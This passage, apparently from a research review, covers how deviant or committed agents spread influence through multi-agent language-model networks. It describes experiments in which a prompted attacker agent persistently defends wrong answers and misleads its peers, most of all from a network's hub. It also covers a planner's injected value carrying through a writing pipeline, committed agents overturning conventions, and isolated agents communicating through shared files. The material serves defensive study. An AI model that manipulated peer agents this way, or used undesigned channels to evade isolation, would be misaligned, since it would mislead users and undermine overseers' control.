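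The difference grows with the size of the group. With twenty agents, the others settle at 0.17 in a fully connected network and average 0.08 in a ring. In the ring, the deviating agent's neighbours settle at 0.43, and each agent further away shifts about 43% as much as the one before it, so the agent on the far side stays below 0.001. The deviation is nearly confined to the agents close to its source, even though the ring is unbroken.

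If the deviant agent is as open to persuasion as the rest, the advantage disappears. The average over six agents is then 0.17 in both networks, but the deviant agent settles at 0.33 in the fully connected network and 0.40 in the ring. In the ring, which is sparser, the other agents are therefore affected slightly less, while the deviant agent keeps more of its deviation.

The table adds the star, calculated in the same way. Except in the first row, the figures leave out the deviant agent.

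| Six agents, one deviant | Fully connected | Ring | Star, deviant at the hub | Star, deviant on the rim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off deviation, final value of the group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Committed agent, average after three revisions | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Committed agent, rounds to halve the remaining gap | 3.8 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 10.2 |
| Committed agent, final value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
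| Committed agent, others 20% stubborn, final average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| The same, most affected agent | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| The same, least affected agent | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The star has only five links, yet it gives both the best and the worst results in the table. The position of a single deviant agent can matter more than the density of the network.

### Stubborn agents in real debates

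Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on debates among language models. Their version separates an agent's attachment to its first view, γ, from its attachment to its current one, α. The two combine into a single number for how strongly peers determine where an agent ends up:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

An agent with ψ near 1 ends up with its peers' view, and one with ψ near 0 keeps its first view. In the fully connected example above, γ is 0.2 and α is 1/6, so ψ is 0.77.

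From this, Abedini and colleagues derived the attacker's share r of the final average opinion in a group of N agents, counting the attacker itself. For an attacker at the hub of a star, it is

r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N

and in a fully connected network it is

r = 1/N + (N − 1)wψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))

where w is the share of its attention to peers that an ordinary agent gives the attacker. The formula for the hub does not contain w, because agents on the rim read nobody else. An attacker in a full network has to compete with the other agents for attention, and an attacker on the rim has to win over the hub before it can reach anyone else.

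Suppose six agents give equal weight to every peer they read. According to the formulas, an attacker at the hub then accounts for more than half of the final average if the other agents' pliability, ψ, is above 0.40. The threshold is 0.77 in the full network and 0.87 on the rim. As the group grows, an attacker's share falls towards zero in the full network and on the rim, but at the hub it never falls below ψ.

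In the experiments, groups of six agents debated for ten rounds. They answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. One agent's prompt presented a randomly chosen wrong answer as the agent's own belief and included an instruction to keep defending it, which the other agents did not know. Each group ran on one of six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B.

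The researchers used only questions that the other five agents all ended up answering correctly when there was no attacker, to separate the attack's effect from ordinary mistakes. The attack's success rate is the share of ordinary agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Averaged over all models and conditions, it was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in the fully connected network and 0.24 with the attacker on the rim.

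This is the same order as in the table, and the numbers are close to the 0.67, 0.40 and 0.19 in the row on stubborn agents. The closeness is partly luck, because the table's 20% stubbornness is only an example, and the share of agents that changed their answer is a different quantity from the average shift in opinion.

A designer often cannot tell in advance which agent will go wrong. If the attacker is equally likely to be any of the six agents, the attacker's average success rate in the star is 0.31, about the same as in the full network. The star is much riskier only if the hub is more likely than the other agents to be attacked or to fail. Hubs in real systems often are, because designers give them the most tools and responsibility.

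In the 2024 *NetSafe* experiment, networks were also safer when agents were farther from the attacker on average, and a star network's performance fell by 29.7% under attack. In the table, distance also protects agents, but only when they are stubborn or the debate is short.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the network. In one setting, where the attacker was very stubborn and persuasive, its success rate averaged over the networks ranged from 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.49 for Ministral 3 14B.

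The agents also reported a probability for every answer option in each round, and Abedini and colleagues later fitted the model to these reports. Unlike the agents in Yazici and colleagues' main experiment, these agents received no numerical weights to follow. The model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the questions. When fitted only to reports through round 7, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10.

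That is a fairly easy test, since opinions usually settle before round 10 and change little in the last three rounds. But the result supports adding a pull towards the initial view, which plain averaging lacks. The evidence concerns wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, where an agent can recall or work out the truth. An agent may have less basis for keeping its view when a peer presses it on how much obedience or privacy matters.

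### One-way chains and layers

In a pipeline, the links run one way, so no consensus builds up. How far a deviation travels depends on the agents' susceptibility, which is the change in an agent's expressed value when the average of its peers moves by one unit. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) reports an average susceptibility of 0.56 for the model Qwen3 8B. In a chain of such agents, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.56 after one step, 0.31 after two and 0.18 after three.

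In a layered version of the chain, five agents take the place of each single agent, and each one reads the whole previous layer. If one agent in the first layer deviates, the average deviation that the second layer reads is only 0.2. Each agent in the second layer then shifts by 0.11, each in the third by 0.06, and each in the fourth by 0.035.

The deviation is diluted only once, when the next layer reads one deviant agent alongside four ordinary ones. After that, all five agents in each layer carry the same small deviation, so later layers have no ordinary agents to dilute it further. The deviations of the five agents in the last layer add up to 0.18, the same as in the chain, but a final output that draws equally on all five deviates less than the chain's. If all five agents in the starting layer deviate, for example because they are copies of one model with the same bias, each agent in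 the last layer shifts by 0.18, which is no better than the chain.

One-way links are also the only ones here that confine a deviation to part of the system. If the third of six agents in a chain deviates, the first two are unaffected. But the final output is still exposed. A deviation in the first agent shrinks to 0.06 of its original size by the end of the chain, while one in the last agent reaches the user in full.

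### Measuring susceptibility for 56 values

Multiplying by 0.56 at every step assumes that agents respond to values in a regular way. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire covering 56 values, from equality and wealth to obedience and a spiritual life. For each value, they wrote ten yes-or-no questions in the style of a person asking for advice, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities in society. Answering "yes" supports the value in seven questions and rejects it in three.

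The agents answered in up to 50 words, and a language model rated how far each answer leaned towards yes or no on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers reversed the scores for the three negative questions, then averaged the scores for all ten questions. The model's scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.8 points on the 224 answers that people also rated.

To measure susceptibility, they showed one agent the answers of five others and varied how strongly those answers supported or rejected the value. The prompts behind the deviant answers came from an automatic search for wording that produced the most extreme scores. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

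y = β x̄ + c

where x̄ is the average score of the five answers, y is the score of the agent that read them, and β is the agent's susceptibility. At a β of 0.56, the agent's own score falls by 2.8 points when the average of its peers falls by 5. The line fitted fairly well, accounting for 72% of the variation with Qwen3 8B and 68% with GPT-4o, averaged over the values.

The table gives each model's average β over all 56 values. The last column gives the result of the chain calculation for a value with that average susceptibility.

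| Model | Average susceptibility | Deviation left after three steps in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.605 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.562 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.452 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.325 | 0.03 |

Small differences per step accumulate, so on these figures a chain of Gemma agents would pass on more than six times as much of a deviation as a chain of Llama agents. Replacing single agents with layers of five would make a smaller difference. The models are all older ones, and their ranking does not obviously follow size or age.

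Differences between values are even larger. With Qwen3 8B, β was 1.05 for preserving one's public image, 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns and 0.89 for curiosity. A β of 1 means the agent fully follows its peers, so a deviation would not shrink along a chain. A β above 1 would make it grow, but the estimate of 1.05 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.44.

Values that concern the welfare of others, which Schwartz calls self-transcendence, moved least. This group, which includes equality, honesty and social justice, had an average β of 0.45, compared with 0.61 to 0.62 for the other three groups. This is mildly reassuring, since developers especially want to keep these values stable, but it may reflect how strongly this particular model endorses them. An agent also still moves almost half a point on these values for every point its peers move.

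The ranking of individual values is less reliable than these group averages. When Liu and colleagues measured β again with new questions, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the original.

### What makes an agent more susceptible

Prompts can change an agent's susceptibility. Agents told to give high weight to others' views were generally more susceptible than agents told to put their own stance first, though the size of the difference varied greatly between values. These instructions are the practical counterpart of γ in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Telling an agent to put its own stance first would presumably also make it less willing to accept a justified correction.

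Agents were also more susceptible when the five peers answered as people from different countries and with different specialities than when all five shared a country and speciality, although the average value score of the peers' answers was mostly the same in both conditions. A deviation may therefore become more persuasive after several agents have put it into their own words, even if they all took it from one source.

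Part of the effect is unrelated to values. Liu and colleagues repeated the test for ten values with peers that sounded very confident but were not told to hold any particular value. The agent's score varied over a range of 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when the peers pushed a value. If the two effects add together, tone alone could account for about a third of the movement.

### From one agent to a whole network

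For networks, Liu and colleagues define a second measure, system susceptibility. They push one agent towards an extreme, average the absolute changes in the output agents' scores, and divide by the size of the push. If an agent starts at 8 and is pushed towards 0, the size of the push is 8. If the output agents' scores then change by one point on average, the system susceptibility is 0.125.

Their simplest test used a layered network with five agents per layer, and every agent in the first layer received the push. They compared three values, with β of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. The deviation persisted through the layers for the value with the highest β and decayed quickly for the one with the lowest. This matches the prediction from multiplying the deviation by β at each step, which leaves 94%, 21% and 2% of it after three steps.

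They then pushed one agent at a time in six different networks, all running on Qwen3 8B. The averages in the table are relative to the pushed agent's actual shift rather than the intended one.

| Network | Agents | Average system susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 6 | 0.212 |
| Chain | 6 | 0.160 |
| Star | 6 | 0.133 |
| Layered | 9 | 0.124 |
| Layered | 11 | 0.112 |
| Tree | 4 | 0.109 |

The mesh, the most densely linked of the three six-agent networks, passed on the most deviation, which fits the idea that dense links increase exposure. But the table is poor evidence for a ranking, as Liu and colleagues warn, because the networks differ in size and the measure averages over each network's output agents. The layered networks have more agents than the others, so their lower averages could come from size as much as from layering. The measure also ignores the direction of a change, so random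 variation in the answers raises it.

Comparisons within a single network are more informative. Three things affected how far a deviation travelled:

- It reached the output more strongly when there was a path from the pushed agent to more of the output agents.
- It had more effect when the pushed agent was in a central position.
- It had less effect when the pushed agent read many others.

The software leaves the agent in place and adds deviant messages to what it reads, so an agent that also reads several ordinary peers takes on less of the deviation. A high in-degree would not restrain a committed agent, which ignores its peers, and can only protect the agents that read a committed agent's messages.

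Liu and colleagues combined these effects into a rough formula for the system susceptibility when agent v is pushed:

S(v) = β R(v) / (1 + d(v))

R is the share of output agents that agent v can reach, and d is v's in-degree, the number of peers it reads. If β is 0.56 and v can reach every output agent, the prediction is 0.56 when v reads no peers and 0.09 when it reads five.

Across 144 combinations of value, network and position, this formula explained only 12% of the variation. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.67 in the mesh and 0.52 in the chain, but −0.23 in the star, where a single agent combines everything. The formula does not include distance, which may be one reason it predicts poorly. For now, a designer who knows the links and the model's average susceptibility cannot predict with much accuracy how far a given deviation will travel.

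### One output agent can drift much further than the rest

Averages can also hide a badly affected agent. In the ring, for example, the committed agent's neighbours shift more than the group as a whole. In a further test by Liu and colleagues with four values and five networks, the most affected output agent changed 2.4 times as much as the average. In 15 of the 60 combinations, at least one output agent moved by more than 0.3 of the push, although the average over all combinations was only 0.10.

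The ratio was between 2.3 and 2.7 in all five networks, so none of these topologies prevented this. The relevant figure depends on how the system uses its outputs. A vote or a summary may keep one deviant answer from changing the result. But if each output agent answers a different customer, one customer will typically receive an answer that has drifted more than twice as far as the average.

### A writing pipeline that passes everything on

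To see what happens in ordinary work, rather than on questionnaires that ask about values directly, Liu and colleagues built a chain of three Qwen3 8B agents to write short opinion pieces. A planner produced an outline with a stance and three arguments, a drafter turned it into about 250 words, and a reviser polished the text without adding new claims. Only the planner's prompt mentioned a value, with instructions to hold it strongly and let it shape the piece.

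The two values were detachment and national security, both of which had a high β. The topics were remote work, AI assistants in education and what makes a meaningful career. Each combination of value and topic ran three times with the added value and three times without it, for 36 runs in all. GPT-5 mini then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly each text endorsed the value.

| Value | Planner's prompt | Outline | Draft | Final text |
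|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | no value added | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment | value added | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | no value added | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security | value added | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The planner's value deviation carried through to the reviser's text almost undiminished. In one piece about careers, the planner wrote about detachment from materialistic concerns, and the reviser opened by writing about redefining success beyond financial gain. Neither of the later agents had any instruction about detachment.

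The chain calculation predicts this result for detachment, where β is 0.99, but not for national security, where β is 0.81. At 0.81, two steps should leave about 66% of the deviation, which would bring the final text to about 6 instead of 7. The division of labour probably explains the difference. The drafter's job is to follow the outline, and the reviser's instructions rule out new claims, so an agent that does either job well will pass the stance on. Susceptibility measured in a debate, where agents are free to disagree, can therefore underestimate how far a deviation spreads in a pipeline.

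The test is small, and scores for the added value were at or near the top of the scale, so it could not detect further growth or a modest weakening of a very strong endorsement. It also included no low-β values for comparison. Still, the difference of three to four points on a seven-point scale is too large to be noise. It suggests that checking the first agent's outline would help more than adding drafting and polishing stages.

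All of this evidence concerns values that agents express in text. The deviations came from prompts designed to be extreme, and nobody tested whether an agent that writes in favour of obedience after reading its peers would also act on it later, without those peers. The tests of topology used a single model and networks without feedback, so they are weak evidence about debates in which the same agents revise their positions over many rounds.

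### Links that nobody designed

Confinement is the most fragile of the three outcomes because it depends on links being absent. In August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated. A shared file or memory can serve as a channel even if it does not appear in the network diagram.

A single link between groups can be enough to spread one agent's deviation. Suppose two fully connected groups of six have no links to each other, and one agent in the first group is committed to 1. Under plain averaging, the first group moves to 1 and the second stays at 0. If one member of the second group starts reading the committed agent, the whole second group eventually moves to 1 as well, though its distance from 1 takes about 29 rounds to halve.

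Stubbornness limits the deviation here too. If each ordinary agent gives 20% of the weight to its initial view, the member that reads the committed agent settles at 0.17 and the rest of its group at 0.07.

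## How many persistent agents it takes to overturn a shared convention

A convention is a choice that each agent makes mainly because the others make it, such as which of two words to use for something. An agent cannot switch conventions by degrees, though its values can shift part of the way towards those of a deviant peer. A few agents that persist in using the other word may have no effect, while a slightly larger group converts everyone. The critical mass is the smallest share of such committed agents that overturns an established convention in at least half of the runs.

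### One round of the naming game

Most of this research uses the naming game, in which two agents at a time each propose a word. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave both agents 100 points for a match and took away 50 for a mismatch. They showed each agent a record of its last five meetings and asked what a player with that record would choose next. The agents had no information that they belonged to a larger group, so none was trying to bring about general agreement.

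Suppose two agents running on Llama 3.1 70B can choose between the words Q and M. With no past meetings in memory, each picks Q 49.2% of the time and M 50.8% of the time. If the first proposes Q and the second proposes M, both lose 50 points. In its next meeting, the first agent has a 95.1% chance of switching to M, and the second has a 99.5% chance of switching to Q. If they had matched, each would have proposed the same word again at least 99% of the time.

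Up to this point the agents treat the two words alike, but they differ if both switch, meet new partners and fail again. The agent that began with M then returns to M 84.8% of the time, while the agent that began with Q returns to Q only 45.1% of the time. Over many meetings, this bias brings most groups to M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one. Testing a single agent without a memory would not have revealed the bias.

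### When everyone can meet everyone

Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups of 24 or 48 agents that already agreed on a word, then added committed agents that always proposed the other one. The critical mass, or share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention, ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. It has been 25% in experiments with people and between 10% and 40% in theoretical models. The strong convention took more committed agents to overturn than the weak one, which groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned without any committed agents.

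Below the critical mass, the groups stayed in a mixed state because the committed agents kept using their own word. Dhayalkar's committed agents likewise broke up agreement more often than they won the group over, although that experiment did not reward agents for matching.

Group size matters too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated populations too large to run with live models. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, and the simulated agents chose words according to these probabilities. Direct runs with live models gave very similar results.

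When choosing between the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. Luck in the first few meetings can decide the outcome in small groups, but it averages out in large ones, leaving the bias in the model's responses to determine the result.

Large Llama populations never settled on one word for two of the eleven pairs, young/old and more/less. For more/less, Flint and colleagues showed mathematically that agreement on either word is unstable, so any small disagreement grows and the population stays mixed.

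### Four networks and up to 100,000 agents

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues took the response tables for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 and placed populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four networks:

- a fully connected network
- a random regular network, in which every agent has four links to randomly chosen others
- a nearly equal network, in which most agents have four or five links and the average is 4.8
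- an unequal network, in which agents have between 4 and 100 links and the average is 8.6

A population counted as having reached consensus once more than 98% of recent meetings produced a match. One round contains as many meetings as there are agents.

With GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, the fully connected network was usually the fastest, followed by the unequal, the nearly equal and the regular network. The delay depended on the word pair. In QwQ populations of 10,000, the regular network took 1.3 times as long as the fully connected one for Mexican/American and 12.2 times as long for she/he. A modest number of extra links removed most of the delay. With 16 links per agent, no QwQ pair took more than 1.8 times as long as it did on the fully connected network, and with 256 links none took more than 1.05 times as long.

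Llama populations did not follow this order. Some of their word pairs showed no clear effect of the network, and three pairs showed the exact reverse order.

The network seldom changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run on the fully connected network and "he" won every run on the regular one. The reversal became stronger as the population grew, so chance does not explain it. It is a clear but rare exception to Dhayalkar's conclusion that topology does not affect where a group ends up.

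### Agreement that depends on keeping the same neighbours

Two Llama pairs never reached consensus in large, fully connected populations, but one of them, young/old, did in sparse ones. Every young/old run on the regular and nearly equal networks reached consensus, at every population size tested, taking about 64 to 79 rounds on the regular network. Runs on the unequal network almost never did. For the other pair, more/less, only 10% of runs on the regular network reached consensus with 1,000 agents, and none did in larger populations.

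In a smaller population of 200 agents, agreement on young/old took an average of 51 rounds on the regular network and 2,160 on the fully connected one. For more/less, the averages were 87 and about 189,000. Removing links slows agreement in most cases but makes it much faster in a few.

Agents in a sparse network have fewer partners and keep the same ones. To separate these two features, Passaro and colleagues ran a control that reshuffled all the links before every meeting but kept each agent's number of links the same. Under this control, neither pair reached consensus on the regular or the nearly equal network in any run. The agents therefore had to meet the same neighbours repeatedly to reach consensus, because having few links was not enough.

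Reshuffling had the opposite effect on the pairs that always reached consensus. It typically shortened the time to consensus by 14%, and by 45% for the ten slowest combinations. Both results probably occur because agents that keep meeting can settle on a word among themselves and reinforce one another. Such groups delay consensus when the rest of the population is heading toward a different word, but they can also help one word become established in a population that would otherwise stay mixed.

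### Hubs, random agents and poorly connected agents

Passaro and colleagues also made what they believe are the first measurements of critical mass for language-model populations on a network. They started with 10,000 agents that all agreed on one word and replaced a fraction of them with committed agents, choosing the best-connected agents, the least-connected agents or a random selection. They adjusted the fraction until the population converted in half of 200 runs.

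The first column of figures in the table is the median critical mass over all four models, eleven word pairs and both directions. The second is a calculation from these medians and the networks' degrees. It estimates how many of an ordinary agent's meetings are with committed agents:

q = p × k(c) / ⟨k⟩

where p is the committed share of the population, k(c) is the average degree of the committed agents and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree of everyone.

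| Network | Committed agents are | Critical mass, p | Share of meetings with them, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | hubs | 3% | 16% |
| Unequal | random agents | 16% | 16% |
| Unequal | low-degree agents | 35% | 17% |
| Nearly equal | hubs | 6% | 13% |
| Nearly equal | random agents | 13% | 13% |
| Nearly equal | low-degree agents | 15% | 13% |

On the unequal network, an attacker needs about 260 committed agents at the hubs, 1,600 at random positions or 3,500 at the least-connected ones. Despite their different sizes, all three groups take part in about the same share of ordinary agents' meetings. A hub's advantage thus seems to come mainly from how often other agents meet it, which in these simulations rises in proportion to its links. A hub with many links but no more meetings than other agents would presumably lose most of this advantage. The calculation uses medians over very different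 word pairs, so it is only a rough guide for any one pair.

The order of the three positions is more certain. In every condition, overturning the convention took no more committed agents when they were placed at hubs than when they were placed at random, and no more at random than at low-degree positions.

Hubs also tended to reach agreement earlier while a population was forming its first convention. By the time they reached a given success rate, they had typically taken part in more than eight times as many meetings as the least-connected agents, which needed about 1.5 times as many rounds to reach the same rate. Overturning the convention still took the fewest persistent agents when they were placed at hubs, so the hubs' early lead did not protect it.

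### Slow to agree but easy to overturn

The next table shows the median critical mass when the committed agents are placed at random positions. It leaves out cases where the population abandoned its convention without any committed agents.

| Model | Convention to overturn | Regular, 4 links | Nearly equal | Unequal | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
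| Phi-4 | weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With Phi-4 and GPT-4o, conventions on the regular network were generally the slowest to form and the easiest to overturn. Overturning Phi-4's strong convention took fewer than half as many committed agents there as on the fully connected network. With Llama, the order reversed, and the strong convention was hardest to overturn on the regular network. QwQ's weak convention followed the same pattern as Phi-4's and GPT-4o's, but its strong convention showed no consistent trend. A designer therefore cannot tell whether a network will resist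 committed agents just from knowing that it delays agreement.

Time to consensus is measured from a state of disagreement, while critical mass is measured from full agreement. Consensus takes longer when local groups of agents keep using different words. Critical mass depends on whether the committed agents can convert a first group that then helps them convert the rest. The local reinforcement that slows consensus can speed up this conversion.

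At the 12.8% committed share in the Phi-4 figures, committed agents make up 12.8% of an ordinary agent's partners on average in both the regular and the fully connected network. In the fully connected network, this share is roughly the same for every agent. In the regular network, about 8% of ordinary agents have at least two committed agents among their four neighbours, so they face the new word in half or more of their meetings. These agents are likely to switch first, and their remaining neighbours then hear the new word more often too.

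But some agents in the regular network have no committed neighbours. This is true of about a third of the agents when 23.7% are committed, which is just enough to overturn Llama's strong convention in the fully connected network. These agents hear only the old word until one of their neighbours adopts the new one. How a model responds to a memory containing both words probably determines whether the agents with committed neighbours or those without them decide the outcome, which could be why Llama differs. Passaro and colleagues did not test this explanation with committed agents, but it fits their mathematical analysis, in which a regular network with constantly reshuffled links behaves like a fully connected one whatever its degree.

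A convention can also be less secure than its critical mass suggests, because attackers need not replace it in one step. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that committed agents can sometimes succeed with smaller numbers than a direct attack requires by moving the population first to a third convention and then to their target. Such routes are rare, and the study covers only populations in which every agent can meet every other. The networked experiments offered only two words, so agents could not take an indirect route.

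### Memory and agreement that stays local

Agents can also match their neighbours without the whole population agreeing on a word. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied this in their eight networks of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. They call the four networks with short paths decentralised and the other four, which often contain tight clusters, centralised. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 meetings.

They counted a run as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if more than one letter was still in use. The match rate in the table is the share of the last 50 meetings in which the two agents chose the same letter.

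| Meetings remembered | Decentralised: meetings until settled | Decentralised: match rate | Centralised: meetings until settled | Centralised: match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 99.6% | 926 | 94.2% |
| 10 | 615 | 85.2% | 190 | 89.1% |

A longer memory slowed settling in the decentralised networks but made the centralised networks settle almost five times as fast. However, the centralised networks did not settle on a single letter, and they kept more letters in use than the decentralised networks did. A longer memory left more letters in use in both types of network.

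Mehdizadeh and Hilbert argue that agents in a tight cluster keep receiving the same letters from one another, and that a long memory accumulates this consistent signal until each cluster becomes fixed on its own letter. With a memory of two, agents have too little evidence to settle even within their cluster. In a decentralised network, a long memory preserves outdated or conflicting information, which makes agents slower to change letters.

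Agents that connected separate parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents in the same network did, because their neighbours on different sides used different letters. The difference was larger with a memory of five or ten than with a memory of two.

Such a network can therefore settle quickly into a stable state in which agents still disagree, and a designer who monitors only the match rate could miss this. A divided population also has no single convention for committed agents to overturn. The experiment included no committed agents, and Passaro and colleagues fixed memory at five meetings, so the effect of memory on critical mass in a network is unknown.

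Most of these results come from one model, Gemini. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the recorded memories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 94.2%. This agreement makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to Gemini, though small differences per choice can add up over 1,600 meetings.

### When agents want different outcomes

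In the naming game, an agent earns the same points for a match on either word. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) gave agents a reason to disagree. Each of 36 agents chose between red and blue and could see its neighbours' choices. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 agreed within 50 rounds, each agent received £0.20 if the agreed colour was the one it preferred and £0.15 if it was not. Otherwise, they received nothing.

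Six open models, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 129 of 180 (71.7%). Jones and colleagues link GPT-5.6 Sol's higher rate to its lower stubbornness, which they measure by how long an agent keeps its preferred colour when most of its neighbours show the other colour. GPT-5.6 Sol was also more likely to follow the majority of its neighbours.

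Without messages, even these agents did not reach consensus in any of the 30 games on one network, which consisted of nine tight groups of four with a single link from each group to the next. They succeeded in 129 of the 150 games in the other conditions. When neighbours could exchange messages, some games on the clustered network did end in consensus, but later than on the other networks.

This fits Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's finding that clusters can hold on to different conventions. A modest preference might also be enough to prevent agreement, since agents that would lose only a quarter of their payoff by giving way still mostly failed to agree. Some of the open models may instead have been poor at coordinating, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no condition in which all the agents preferred the same colour. None of these agents was committed, so the results concern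 how agreement forms and offer little evidence about how it is overturned.

### From words to values

An agent in the naming game has almost no reason to keep using a word except that others use it. It loses nothing by switching, and it earns points as soon as its partners switch too. Values may be harder to change, because training can give a model a tendency to favour honesty, for example, whatever its peers express. If so, overturning such values probably takes a larger critical mass than overturning a word.

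Many of the word pairs concern gender, race or age, but a population that settles on "she" over "he" has still only adopted a label, with no sentence around it and no decision that depends on it. Flint and colleagues explicitly distinguish the collective bias they measure from misalignment with human values. They found similar effects of group size when agents gave short reasons for their choices, but the agents were still choosing labels.

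Overturning QwQ's convention for the pair gay/straight required 99.2% of the population to be committed agents in one direction, but only 1.3% in the other. Both figures were the same on the regular and the fully connected networks, so the model's own bias mattered far more than the network's structure. These results suggest that an anchored value could be similarly hard to dislodge in any network, and that a few persistent agents could easily move a population towards a value its model is already biased towards.

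*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared anchors and conformity directly, using pairs of opinions instead of words. It estimated the pull of the majority separately from the agent's own bias. In groups of 20 to 500 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini, the pull of the majority stayed stable or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias tended to shrink. An agent's bias thus anchors its opinion, but may do so less well in a large group. The comparison of group sizes covered only three pairs of opinions.

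The percentages in this research are therefore a poor guide for values, and the effect of density is uncertain even for words. The effect of position is more likely to carry over, because it held for all four models and how often agents meet explains it simply. It also agrees with the debate experiments, where an attacker at the hub of a star network did the most damage.
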